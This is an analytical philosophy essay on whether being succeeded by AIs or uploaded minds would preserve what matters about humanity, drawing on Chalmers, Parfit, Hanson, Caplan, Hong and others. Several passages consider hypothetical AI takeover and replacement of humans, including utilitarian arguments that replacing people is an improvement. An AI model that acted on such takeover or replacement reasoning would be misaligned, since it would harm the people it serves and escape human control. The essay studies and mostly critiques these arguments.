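Suppose a botanist has spent her life restoring a wetland. Her son rejects everything she values and would pave it over. A stranger in another country has read all her books and would carry on the work. The botanist may well love her son, but she will want the stranger to look after the wetland. Succession by AI likewise raises two questions, whether we care how our successors fare and whether we want them to be in charge, and we can answer yes to the first and no to the second.

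But the stranger learned from the botanist's books, and descent includes teaching, so both the stranger and her son descend from her. She also shares years of family life with her son. To separate descent from values, we can suppose that she gave her son up at birth and never saw him again, and that the stranger arrived at the same values and methods without having heard of her. His descent from her matters if she would still be especially sorry to hear that he was ill, but not if she feels no more for him than for anyone else. Even if it matters, it gives her no reason to hand him the wetland.

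An adopted child is raised by her parents but doesn't share their genes. Rulli points out that adopted children take on their families' customs, language and beliefs as readily as other children do, so parents who hope to live on through what they pass down lose nothing by adopting. She grants that genes matter somewhat when a hospital has just swapped two newborns, since most people think each couple has reason to prefer its genetic child. But she considers it obvious that parents with both adopted and biological children must not favour the biological ones.

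Rulli also doubts that creation alone has any merit. Nobody praises a father who boasts of his many children but has never met or cared for any of them. A company that switched on a million AIs and then ignored them would deserve about as little praise.

Adopted children are still human, but suppose a couple raised a child built from electronic components exactly as they would have raised an adopted baby. If someone could love the baby but not the electronic child, the reason can't be genetic descent, because neither child is genetically descended from the couple. They may doubt that the electronic child feels anything, or care that it isn't human.

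One of Hanson's readers asked whether super-intelligent llamas would be our descendants if people genetically engineered them and looked after them. The llamas would have brains and nerves much like ours, so there would be little doubt that they could feel, and they would come from us by design and upbringing. Someone who would gladly leave the world to the llamas, but not to AIs with the same education and values, is probably worried about machines in particular, perhaps because they doubt that machines are conscious. Someone who rejects both may want successors who are human or born to us.

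Another reader asked how people would feel if a single family, from a different ethnic group and culture from their own, produced all of the Earth's future inhabitants. Those inhabitants would be human, but nearly everyone alive today would have no descendants among them. A person who minds this wants their own family or culture to continue, and should also be wary of calling AIs "our" descendants if a handful of companies build them.

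Descent may matter more to what we owe our successors than to whether we should want them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) that if we created AIs socially and psychologically similar to us, we would owe them more than we owe human strangers. Like parents, we would be responsible for their existence and probably, to a large extent, for their happiness or misery. This is a reason to treat such AIs well, and perhaps to think hard before making any. But by Christiano's distinction between kindness and control, it isn't a reason to give them control of the planet.

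### Aliens or engineered descendants?

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would be happy to grant AIs some control of the future, just as he would grant it to human children who did not share his exact values. Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, also compares AIs with genetically engineered humans, who would presumably become more intelligent than the rest of us. He would expect such humans to work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing the government.

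Barnett also replied to someone who thought a universe run by aliens might keep 50 to 90% of the value of one run by humans, while one run by AIs that took over might keep only 10 to 30%. He found this bizarre, since people train AIs on human data and will try hard to align them. He thought it was a bit like preferring an alien takeover to a handover to our own genetically engineered descendants.

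Most people would choose the engineered descendants over the aliens, but the two cases differ in nearly every way. The descendants come from us, are at least partly human, and probably share more of our values. They also receive power from us, while the aliens seize it. Barnett's opponent relied on this last difference. He was judging only AIs that had taken over, and he saw a takeover as strong evidence that their makers had failed to give them the intended values. He was fairly content with handing over the future through slow and careful genetic engineering.

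To isolate descent, suppose that we invite both groups, that both have our values, and that engineering has given our descendants exactly the same bodies as the aliens. The only difference left is that one group's ancestors lived on Earth. A reader who still feels strongly that the future should go to that group cares about descent, while one whose preference has faded was responding to the values, the bodies or the invitation.

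### Two identical civilisations

An even cleaner pair of cases involves no living bodies. Two possible civilisations of AIs are identical in every detail. Both would be conscious and happy, and would care about what we care about. Humans would build one, and strangers in a distant galaxy who have never heard of us would build the other after hitting on the same design by chance. Neither civilisation would keep any record of its makers. Both groups of makers are about to die out peacefully, and only one of the civilisations can come into existence.

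Anyone who prefers the civilisation that humans would build must care about where a civilisation comes from, because the two differ in no other way. Schwitzgebel's parental duties can't explain the preference, since neither civilisation exists yet. A wish to be remembered can't explain it either, since the scenario leaves no records of us. If someone has a preference only when the records are restored, they wanted somebody to remember us rather than descendants.

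If the strangers have just as good a reason to prefer their own civilisation as we have to prefer ours, the reason is partial, like a father's hope that his daughter will win a race. To claim that the strangers should prefer ours too, we would have to identify something better about it, and the case rules out any such difference.

How strongly someone prefers successors descended from us matters as much as whether they have that preference. Anna, the invented respondent from earlier sections, gives AIs with our values 60 points. Suppose she was thinking of AIs made by humans, and gives 55 to the identical civilisation that the strangers would build. Descent is then worth 5 points to her, compared with the 30 she takes off when such AIs replace humans. If an empty universe scores 0, she would choose our civilisation over theirs even at a risk of up to one in twelve that nobody succeeds us,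 because (1 − 1/12) × 60 = 55.

Ben might give both civilisations 20 points. Descent would then not matter to him among AIs, but it could still matter among humans. To find out, we could offer him two identical human populations, one descended from us and the other evolved on a distant planet by an extremely unlikely coincidence. If he has a preference only in this second pair, he values descent by birth but not descent by design.

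People's preferences may also depend on whether the successors are good. If both AI civilisations would be equally cruel, some people who preferred the one descended from us when both were kind would now prefer the one built by strangers, much as a mother would rather a murderer in the news were someone else's son. For these people, descent makes a good future better and a bad one worse, so its value can't be represented by a fixed number of points.

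## Has humanity survived if only uploaded minds remain?

An upload is a mind that runs on a computer as a detailed copy of a particular person's brain. It has that person's memories, character and values, but no living body. If every human became an upload, value continuity would hold and biological continuity would end. Even with the two separated this cleanly, regretting such a world doesn't necessarily show that someone values biology or is loyal to the species. They may regret it because they believe that uploads feel nothing, or that everybody died and left copies behind.

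### Three ways to make an upload

Suppose Maria, a schoolteacher, lies in a scanner that records every connection in her brain without harming her. Engineers run the recording on a computer, and someone wakes up there, remembers Maria's childhood and asks about her pupils. Meanwhile, Maria goes home. Few people would say that she has moved into the computer. If a technician proposed killing her and said she would live on as the copy, she would refuse.

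Now suppose the scanner has to cut a brain into thin slices to read it. It produces the same copy, with all of Maria's memories, but leaves no original to go home afterwards. Anyone who says she survives this time must explain how destroying her brain could have helped her. One answer is that a person lives on in a copy as long as nobody else has an equal claim to be that person. Another is that the copy is never Maria, which is easier to see when the scan is harmless.

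A slower procedure makes it harder to say when anybody dies. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) uses a story modelled on one by Hans Moravec, in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function onto a computer. When they have finished, the machines shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Someone who would never agree to the slicing might agree to this, yet both procedures could end with the same program running on the same machine. Anyone who thinks humanity would survive gradual uploading but not slicing can't be objecting to the lack of biology, because neither future contains a living human.

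Uploading can also change more than the body. Whoever controls an upload can duplicate it, pause it, speed it up or edit it. A thought experiment can exclude these powers by stipulating that each person becomes exactly one upload that runs at normal speed and that nobody may alter. The uploads also need robotic or simulated bodies, so that they can still dance, eat and hold hands. They need children too, because eight billion minds that never die and never raise anyone would differ from humanity in far more than what they are made of. If a reader warms to the uploads once they can have children, the reader was objecting to the lack of new generations rather than the loss of biology.

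### Would the uploads feel anything?

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument that uploaded minds would have experiences. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers, a philosopher, defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts: how many parts there are, which states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on signals from outside. It does not depend on what the parts are made of. Chalmers argues for the principle by imagining that the parts of one brain are gradually replaced.

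1. Suppose the principle is false. Then there could be a robot whose silicon chips have exactly the organisation of Maria's brain, but which feels nothing.
2. We can imagine a series of cases that leads from Maria to the robot. In each case a chip takes over from one more neuron and responds to every signal just as the neuron did, so Maria's behaviour never changes.
3. Somewhere along the series her experience disappears, either all at once or by fading.
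4. If it disappears all at once, the replacement of a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. The known laws of nature contain no jumps of this kind.
5. If it fades, somebody in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees tepid pink where Maria sees bright red, and feels a twinge where she has a throbbing headache. Joe reasons as well as Maria does, but he insists that the red is bright and the headache awful. He is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
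6. Both possibilities are very implausible, so the robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. He notes that some patients who have gone blind sincerely deny it, but replies that their reasoning is impaired while Joe's is not. The philosopher John Searle imagined a grimmer case, in which a patient knows he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's horror would require some change in how his brain works, and by stipulation there is none.

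An upload, though, is a program rather than a network of chips arranged like a brain. Chalmers addresses this difference by extending the series of replacements. Tiny people could replace the neurons, then take over one another's tasks and keep written records, until one of them did all the work. He thinks that if the pattern of causes survives, even among marks on paper, so does the experience. Some readers will take this as a reason to believe that programs can be conscious, and others as a sign that an earlier step in the argument is wrong.

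Critics reject different steps of the argument. Someone who doubts that the robot is conscious already doesn't trust its report of seeing red, and Joe gives the same report in the same words. We can find it implausible that Joe is mistaken only if we trust introspection in a half-silicon brain, but all our evidence that introspection works comes from brains made of neurons.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disputes Chalmers's dancing qualia argument, in which surgeons fit Maria with a silicon copy of part of her brain and a switch between the two. If silicon produced different experiences, an apple could look red, then blue, then red again to her as the surgeons flipped the switch, and she would never notice. Chalmers finds this absurd, but Schwitzgebel argues that introspection could easily miss a real change if the new circuit sends exactly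 the same signals to the front of the brain as the old one did.

Someone could also accept Chalmers's principle and still doubt that uploads are conscious. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can have the right organisation. Chalmers agrees that his principle would not apply to silicon if silicon could not do a neuron's job.

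Doubts about whether uploads are conscious can look like an attachment to biology. A reader might not care what minds are made of, score a world of living people at 90 and a world without experience at 0, and think there is a two-in-three chance that uploads are conscious. She would then give a world of uploads 2/3 × 90 = 60 points. Anna, the invented respondent, also gives 60 to AIs with our values, but she does so because they are not human. A researcher who sees only the score can't tell which reason is behind it.

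### Would anybody survive?

Philosophers are more inclined to say that uploading kills. The research index PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to take its 2020 survey, and 1,785 did. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,016 of them gave a view on replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54% accepted or leaned towards "death" and 27% towards "survival". Only about a sixth of the participants had to answer this question, and answering was optional for the rest, so people interested in the topic may be overrepresented.

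The same survey included a question about a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds an exact replica from new matter. Of 1,575 respondents, 40% leaned towards death and 35% towards survival. Like uploading, the teletransporter copies a person and destroys the original, but the replica is still flesh and blood. For uploading, 54% leaned towards death. If the two sets of respondents were alike, the change from flesh to computer adds only about 14 percentage points, and some of those could come from doubts about whether an upload would be conscious. On the PhilPapers question of whether some future AI systems would be conscious, 39% leaned towards yes and 27% towards no.

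Another result suggests the same. Only 19% of the philosophers leaned towards a biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism. Even if all of them called uploading death, 35 of the 54 percentage points for that answer would have to come from philosophers who did not lean towards the biological view.

One can also ask how much risk a person would take to avoid being copied. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, a thesis arguing that people can survive uploading, Taveira (2025) imagines a patient dying after a car crash. Doctors can scan her brain and have a supercomputer control a new, brainless body, or they can move her own brain into such a body in a dangerous operation. Suppose the scan is safe and the patient would choose it only if the transplant had more than an 80% chance of killing her. Then the scan is worth about a fifth of certain survival to her. This measures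 how far she trusts the scan to save her, but not what she thinks of a world of uploads, which she might consider good even if she didn't expect to live in it.

### From a person to a species

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that survival in the strict sense is less important than we suppose. He imagined surgeons who could replace any proportion of his cells, and the same proportion of his memories and traits, with those of the film star Greta Garbo. If they changed almost nothing, Parfit would wake up, but if they changed everything, the patient would be a replica of Garbo. It is hard to believe that, somewhere in between, replacing a few more cells and one more memory would make the difference between his living and dying. Parfit concluded that the question "Will it be me?" is empty in the middle cases, because once we know which cells, memories and traits the patient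 has, there is nothing left to find out.

He also imagined surgeons dividing his brain and putting each half into a new body, with both patients waking up with his character and memories. They are two people, so they can't both be Parfit, and neither has a better claim than the other. Strictly, he has not survived. Yet he would have survived if only one half of the operation had worked, and he didn't see how a double success could be a failure. He decided that what matters is that somebody will be psychologically continuous with him, linked to him by overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. Any reliable cause of this continuity is enough. On his view, an upload would give Maria about as much as ordinary survival does, whether or not we call it Maria.

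Some of this also applies to a species. Suppose the descendants of settlers on two distant planets evolve over a million years into two new species, while the humans on Earth die out. Neither species is *Homo sapiens*, but both keep our libraries and tell our jokes. It would be odd to mourn because there are two heirs instead of one. The word "humanity" is also at least as vague as the name "Parfit". If we knew who was alive, what they remembered, what they cared about and how they came to exist, we would learn nothing more by asking whether they were still humanity.

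But knowing that a question about a name is empty doesn't tell us which of the underlying facts to care about. Parfit's reason for choosing psychology concerns a person's own future. Maria wants to know whether anybody will remember her life and carry out her plans. A species has no memories or plans of its own for anyone to continue. If disease killed the last of the kakapo, the flightless parrots of New Zealand, while computers kept running perfect copies of all their brains in a simulated forest, every parrot would have a successor with its memories. Conservationists would still say that they had lost the kakapo.

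The survival of a group also differs from the survival of its members. An orchestra can outlast all its original players, or disband while they are still alive. So far, individual humans have died and the species has continued. Universal uploading might reverse this, giving every person what Parfit thinks matters in survival while the species ends. Someone who fully accepts Parfit's view of persons can therefore still regret the end of biological humanity.

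*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a research agenda that focuses on preventing human extinction, partly because people can agree more easily on what counts as extinction than on what counts as a catastrophe. Critch and Krueger ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations continued to operate. They leave the question open because they suspect the answer would not greatly affect most current approaches to safety, though it could become important later.

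Critch and Krueger may be right about current research, but whether uploaded minds count as humanity affects their definitions. They call an extremely powerful AI misaligned if its deployment would create conditions that the human species can't survive. They expect such conditions to arise easily, because people need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work on Mars. Suppose an AI uploaded everybody and then let the atmosphere disappear. That AI is misaligned by their definition if humanity means the biological species, but if humanity includes emulations, the AI has made humanity much harder to kill.

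### Caplan and Hanson on a world of ems

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do almost all the work. Most of them are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, and they run fast enough to live through millennia in a calendar year. Biological humans own much of this world at first and live like wealthy retirees.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked his colleague Hanson to rate some futures from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best), and published the answers on Econlib (2016). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans continue without any AI until they go extinct naturally. He gave 5 to reaching the age of ems, and 4.9 to reaching it but having biological humans go extinct a year later. Caplan replied that the extinction would be "the worst thing that ever happened", and that even an infinite population of ems would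 not make up for it.

Hanson protested that 0.1 points is an enormous harm if the whole future is enormously valuable. For example, if the three points between 2 and 5 represent 30 trillion good lives, a tenth of a point represents a trillion. His scores still make the loss of biological humanity one thirtieth as important as the step from no AI to ems. But Hanson explained that he prefers the em future because it has a decent chance of continuing further, so the 3 points may reflect only how long each future lasts. A comparison of biology alone would have to give humans and ems the same population and the same number of centuries.

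Caplan's horror also combines two objections. He pictures robots massacring everyone Hanson knows, and he doubts that ems would be conscious. In the exchange that followed, he complained that Hanson's book says almost nothing about the lives of biological people, and in the Bet On It post *The Age of Em* he wrote that this neglect makes sense only if ems are literally conscious. Hanson accused Caplan of believing that only creatures made of many atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen, which makes up most of a human body's weight) can be conscious or have moral value. If Caplan became convinced that ems feel as much as he does, his objection might shrink a great deal, but the exchange doesn't show what would remain of it.

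The two economists also imagine different kinds of ems. Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality", because most people, and therefore legal systems, would not see them as human. He thinks owners would use terror to make them work. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that most people in history have not been slaves, even under strong competition, and that threats of pain don't get good creative work out of anyone. He compares ems to the few hundred most productive people alive today. A world of terrified workers would be awful even if they were biological humans, so the dispute is partly about how ems would be treated as workers.

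Caplan and Hanson also disagree about the danger to biological humans. Caplan calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans own, the chance over a calendar year would be about 40%. This is correct if there are around 100 em generations in a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is about 0.39. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope but no guarantees.

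Two readers suggested better cases. One asked how bad it would be to wake up tomorrow and find that everyone in the world was now in a computer, mentally unchanged and with cheap robot bodies available. Nobody would have been enslaved or hunted down, and people's values would be the same. The other reader doubted that people could go extinct once uploaded minds existed, because those minds could presumably assemble a human genome and bring biological humans back whenever they liked. People who object to extinction mainly because it is permanent may therefore not consider this extinction.

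### Who approves of uploading?

Laakasuo and colleagues presented their story about the scientist to 952 people in four studies: 268 Americans online, groups of 160 and 221 visitors to a public library in Finland, and 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations. Participants rated the scientist's conduct, for example whether he had acted immorally or deserved punishment.

The most relevant result comes from the group of 160. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to a version in which the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. The destination made no significant difference to people's approval. If people had objected to the loss of a living body, they should have approved more of the chimpanzee version, since a chimpanzee is alive. However, each version had only about 40 readers, enough to detect a fairly large difference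 but not a modest one. Ending up in a chimpanzee is also undignified, which could have lowered approval for a separate reason. A better comparison would include a version in which the scientist wakes up in a new human body, which Laakasuo and colleagues did not test.

With the 221 visitors, the researchers varied whether the scientist's heart kept beating after his brain had stopped, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. Neither change had a detectable effect. People's own traits predicted their answers better. Those who cared a lot about purity and those who were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more, while science fiction fans approved of it more. Among the students, these three traits together explained only about 9% of the variation in approval.

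In the larger library group, people who feared death approved more of uploading, though the link was no longer significant once the analysis included disgust. Laakasuo and colleagues also report more approval among people who condemn suicide, and infer that participants did not see uploading as dying. That finding is uncertain because they describe the scale as one on which people who accept suicide score high, which would reverse the result.

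Later work has linked other traits to people's views on mind uploading. Laakasuo, Sundvall and Francis (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, surveyed 1,007 people and found less approval of it among those who believed in an afterlife or felt that their existence mattered. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* describes another study by Laakasuo, in which manipulative people who think the end justifies the means were more likely to approve.

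These findings are evidence about attitudes to mind uploading, and only indirectly about succession. In the story, one scientist uploads himself and the species continues without him. Participants who condemned him can't have been defending biological continuity, because he didn't threaten it. To learn what people think of a humanity made up only of uploads, researchers would need a story in which everyone uploads.

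### A stranger's copy and a new AI

People who think about uploading tend to imagine being uploaded themselves, and their hopes or fears for themselves may decide their answer. We can avoid this by imagining a stranger instead. Suppose a harmless scanner recorded a bus driver's brain when he was forty, and he died peacefully at ninety. Engineers now have one computer, on which they can run either the driver's upload or a newly designed AI with the same values. Both would be conscious and equally happy. Running the upload wouldn't rescue the driver, because he has already lived his life.

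Neither candidate is alive, so someone who would still rather run the upload isn't showing a preference for biology. Both also descend from humans, the AI by design and the upload by copying. But the upload came from a particular person and has a human kind of mind, which daydreams, forgets names and gets songs stuck in its head. To test which of these differences matters, suppose the engineers simulate an ordinary human brain that isn't a copy of anyone's, and raise it from infancy among simulated parents until it shares the driver's values. A reader who finds this mind as good as the driver's upload, and better than the AI, wants human kinds of minds to continue. A reader who still prefers the upload wants a link to someone who really lived.

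Comparing the driver's upload with the simulated brain, rather than with a new AI, also keeps doubts about consciousness from deciding the choice. Chalmers's argument, if it works, supports consciousness in anything with the functional organisation of a human brain. That covers the upload and the simulated brain, but a new AI might be organised completely differently. Unless readers firmly accept that all three are conscious, they have more reason to believe it of the upload than of the AI, and may prefer the upload for that reason alone.

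The difference between an upload and an AI could also disappear gradually. In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik imagine someone who buys a series of brain enhancements from 2025 onwards and by 2250 runs entirely on silicon. They write that the only real difference between this person and an AI of standard design is their origin. As with the two identical civilisations, a reader who would give the future to a million such people, but not to a million AIs just like them, is judging them only by their history.

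To test whether biology itself matters, we have to compare uploads with living people again. Ben, the other invented respondent, gives 90 points to humans with our values and 20 to AIs with our values, so he seems to care a lot about biology. Suppose he also gives 80 to a world of conscious uploads with bodies and children. Then only 10 points of the 70-point gap depend on living bodies and birth. The other 60 are for human minds, or for a link to real people, which uploads can also have. If he gives the uploads 25 instead, he does want living humans.

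## Does replacing humans one by one, or over generations, change the verdict?

A population can change in small steps, just as one brain can change neuron by neuron. It might change over thousands of generations, or people might be replaced one at a time until no humans remain. Gradual replacement can lead to exactly the same world as a sudden takeover. If someone welcomes that world when it arrives slowly but rejects it when it arrives quickly, their judgment must depend on how the world came about, since its inhabitants have the same biology and values in both cases.

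### Chimpanzees and llamas

The opponent of successionism who would not exchange their family for smarter, kinder people would still let humans improve indefinitely if the change were extremely gradual and each generation gave rise to the next and approved of it. Nobody would then be replaced at any particular moment. The writer compares this to chimpanzees evolving into humans, though strictly both species descend from an earlier ape. The writer contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, and they then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

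Most readers will prefer the story that ends with humans, but they have a stake in it because they would not exist otherwise. The llamas also sterilise the chimpanzees without their consent. A better pair of stories would have the same ending and no coercion. Suppose apes live on two distant planets, and ten million years later both planets have wise, woolly creatures with identical bodies and values. On one planet the creatures descend from the apes, while on the other they descend from the apes' livestock, and the apes died out because they lost interest in having young. A reader who thinks something went wrong only on the second planet cares about descent by birth.

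Some people told the writer that anyone who accepts slow evolution should also accept a fast and faithful simulation of it. Engineers would upload the writer's family, run their lives and those of their offspring at enormous speed, and release the remote descendants to repopulate the world. At a million times normal speed, a million years of family history, or 40,000 generations of 25 years, would take one year. The writer thinks this might be fine if the program had no bugs and the simulated people's lives were as real as ours. But the computer would have to run every life in full, not just calculate the final generation, because the writer values their children for their own sake and not for the grandchildren they may produce.

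How much calendar time passes therefore matters little to the writer, but it might matter a great deal to the neighbours, who would see strangers come out of the computer a year after the family went in. To them, the change would be almost as abrupt as the llamas' takeover.

The writer also imagines editing their own genes one at a time until they become their own remote descendant. They are uncertain about this case, but would perhaps agree to it if they could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it.

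| Case | Unbroken living line | Endorsement at each step | Full lives in between | Writer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees become humans | Yes | No | Yes | Accepts |
| Llamas replace chimpanzees | No | No | Yes | Rejects |
| Full simulation of descendants | Yes | Possible | Yes | Perhaps accepts |
| Simulation of the last generation only | No | No | No | Rejects |
| Editing oneself gene by gene | Yes, within one life | Yes | Not applicable | Perhaps accepts |

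The writer lists endorsement as a condition, but it can't explain all these verdicts, because no chimpanzee ever endorsed the next step towards humans. Full lives in between can't explain them either, since the llamas lived such lives for thousands of generations. Requiring an unbroken line of living beings from start to finish fits every verdict, although the writer's stated reason for rejecting the shortcut is that it leaves out lives worth living.

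But an unbroken line of descent doesn't settle which descendant counts as humanity's heir. The ape species that gave rise to us also gave rise to chimpanzees, and that line is unbroken too. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026), which covers biological lineages as well as modified AI systems, makes the general point that structural continuity may leave open which descendant continues the original. Anyone who says that humanity lives on in one branch but not in another needs a further reason, such as shared values.

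Endorsement also has a problem, which one of the writer's readers described from experience. In 2010 this reader would have been horrified by the person they became by 2025. They fought the changes for months but now fully endorse them. If endorsement has to come beforehand, the reader should not have changed, but endorsement afterwards proves little, because successful brainwashing also leaves its victims satisfied.

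### Is an AI takeover like a change of generations?

Another reader told the writer that anyone who is happy for their grandchildren to replace them is already a successionist in a sense, and is only arguing about the terms. The utilitarian critic who compared an AI takeover with an asteroid similarly points out that each generation that runs the world grows old and dies, and new people take over. The critic thinks an AI takeover would be more like this than like the end of all complex life, and doubts that it would obviously be much worse. The critic still regards the deaths as a catastrophe, but adds that everyone also dies in the ordinary turnover of generations.

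The most obvious difference between an AI takeover and ordinary succession by our descendants is that a takeover can kill people. A girl killed at eight may lose seventy years of life, but she loses none by being succeeded by her grandchildren. This difference would disappear if the AIs waited for people to die naturally, as they do in Shiller's voluntary dwindling.

Even then, the comparison is persuasive partly because nobody can avoid old age. If doctors found a cure for ageing and a government withheld it from everyone over ninety so that new generations could take over, most people would be appalled. We accept the turnover of generations largely because we can't stop it, so our acceptance is poor evidence that a replacement we could prevent would be harmless.

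Generations also overlap, and the old usually hand over their jobs, houses and offices one at a time, under rules they accept. A takeover in a single day gives nobody the chance to agree. One of the critic's opponents adds that living people have obligations to the generations after them, and so have no right to trade away those generations' influence to AIs. This objection is good if humans go on existing without power, but weaker if people freely stop having children, because then no later generations exist to lose their influence.

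Finally, parents bring up their children, and a toy model from an alignment researcher who debated the critic shows why this could matter. Suppose people could build a million moral outlooks from the concepts we share, and living people hold a thousand of them, including yours. If our successors inherit those thousand and give them equal influence, your outlook has a weight of 1/1,000. If they instead pick S outlooks at random from the million, yours has an S/1,000,000 chance of being included and a weight of 1/S if it is, so its expected weight is 1/1,000,000 whatever S is. By this measure, starting afresh is a thousand times worse for you than inheritance.

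The critic replies, as Hanson does, that AIs trained on human data will not start from scratch, and that future humans may not keep our values either. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed 500 years ago. Real children and real AIs probably both lie somewhere between the model's two extremes. The model also gives biology no special role, because an AI that learned all thousand outlooks from us would preserve more of our values than children who rejected every one.

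Barnett vehemently disagrees with many people's values but says he would not deny them their legal rights. This reasoning supports giving AIs with different values a share of control, but not letting them replace everyone, just as political opponents' right to vote doesn't entitle them to be the only voters.

Suppose each generation adopts more AI children and has fewer human ones, until after five generations no humans remain. Everyone lives a full life and agrees to the arrangement, and the AI children absorb their parents' values just as well as human children do now. Someone who still thinks this is worse than an ordinary change of generations is objecting to the end of human bodies or human births.

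### A hundred small improvements

Replacement could also proceed one person at a time. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) describes "super-beneficiaries", beings far more efficient than humans at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might qualify because they could be cheap to run, experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, or feel pleasures that human brains can't produce. If such beings already existed, simple utilitarianism would require us to give them everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful.

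Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, calls these beings "supers" and sets out the case for replacing us as a series of small steps.

1. The resources that sustain one happy human could sustain 10 supers, each with 100 times as much well-being.
2. Swapping one happy human for 10 such supers makes any population better, if nothing else changes. Hong calls this principle Beneficent Replacement.
3. Start with 100 happy humans and keep making the swap. Each population has one human fewer and 10 supers more than the one before, and is better.
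4. "Better than" is transitive, which means that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.
5. So the last population, with 1,000 supers and no humans, is the best of all.

The argument compares possible future populations, so none of the swaps requires anyone to die. Hong rejects the conclusion but shows that most theories that judge outcomes only by well-being imply it. In the table, each human has 1 unit of well-being and each super has 100.

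| Humans | Supers | Total | Average | Prioritarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 99 | 10 | 1,099 | 10.1 | 199 |
| 50 | 500 | 50,050 | 91 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 990 | 99,001 | 99.9 | 9,901 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Each swap raises both total and average well-being. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off, and one way to represent this is to add up the square roots of everyone's well-being. A super then counts for only 10 times as much as a human, but 10 supers replace each human, so each swap subtracts 1 point and adds 100. Even if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, each swap would still replace one being with ten very happy ones.

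On a strict "person-affecting" view, one world can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The supers would not otherwise have existed, so the swaps are not improvements for them, and the argument fails at its second step. But this view doesn't imply that the world without humans is any worse, so it gives no reason to keep us. It also conflicts with the usual judgment about the non-identity problem, that squandering resources is wrong.

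Hong warns that thinkers who come to see replacing humans as a duty could themselves be an existential risk. Hendrycks claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean heavily that way.

Like Shiller's argument, the sequence changes welfare along with biology. If each human were instead replaced by one AI with exactly the same well-being, the total, average and prioritarian scores would stay at 100, 1 and 100 throughout. On these theories, there would be no reason to make the replacements, but also no loss when the last human is gone.

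### Fairness between groups

Hong's answer, group prioritarianism, applies prioritarianism to groups as well as individuals. One of his examples is a choice between a shopping mall and a nature reserve. The mall would give 1,000 people one unit of well-being each per year, while the reserve would let 100 polar bears live with five units each. The mall produces more total well-being, 1,000 units compared with 500, but many people would save the bears. Hong thinks we can explain this preference as fairness to a worse-off group, without treating biodiversity as a separate value.

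He takes the total well-being of each group, applies a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, and adds the results. Suppose humans get x% of all resources and supers get y%. Supers use resources 1,000 times as efficiently as humans (10 × 100), so the best division maximises √(1000y) + √x, where x + y = 100. At that point, moving a tiny amount from one group to the other doesn't change the total, so 1/(2√x) = √1000/(2√y). This gives y = 1000x and x = 100/1001. Humans get about 0.1% of the resources, and supers get about 99.9%.

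If supers were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the same division, but as a compromise between different moral views. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing under it, and ordinary people might find it over 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

Under the square-root formula, humanity's survival adds very little to the score. The best division of resources scores about 316.4, and giving everything to the supers scores 316.2, so eliminating humanity lowers the score by only 0.05%. In the sequence that starts with 100 humans, replacing the last one raises the score from √1 + √99,000, or about 315.6, to √100,000, or about 316.2. The formula's ideal share for humans would support only a tenth of a person. Replacing the last human lowers the score only if the sequence starts with at least 251.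 Hong acknowledges that 100 underestimates the human population. With enough resources for 8 billion humans, the ideal share would support about 8 million.

A function that levels off more sharply gives a very different answer. With logarithms, the score is log(1000y) + log(x), which equals log(1000) + log(y) + log(x). The supers' greater efficiency adds the same amount however we divide the resources, so the best division is half each. As humanity's share, x, approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no amount of happiness among supers could make up for our disappearance. The idea of fairness between groups doesn't determine which function to use.

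Hong adds a rule that we can't compare populations made up of different groups. Without it, a society could raise its score just by splitting in two. One group with 1,000 units of well-being scores the square root of 1,000, or 31.6, but if bald people and everyone else form separate groups with 500 units each, the roots add up to 44.7. Mildly oppressing bald people until they became a separate group could then improve the world. Under Hong's rule, it would make the world neither better nor worse. The same is true of the first swap in the sequence, since it also creates a new group. But once supers exist, we can compare futures with and without humans, and Hong concludes that letting humanity die out would be worse.

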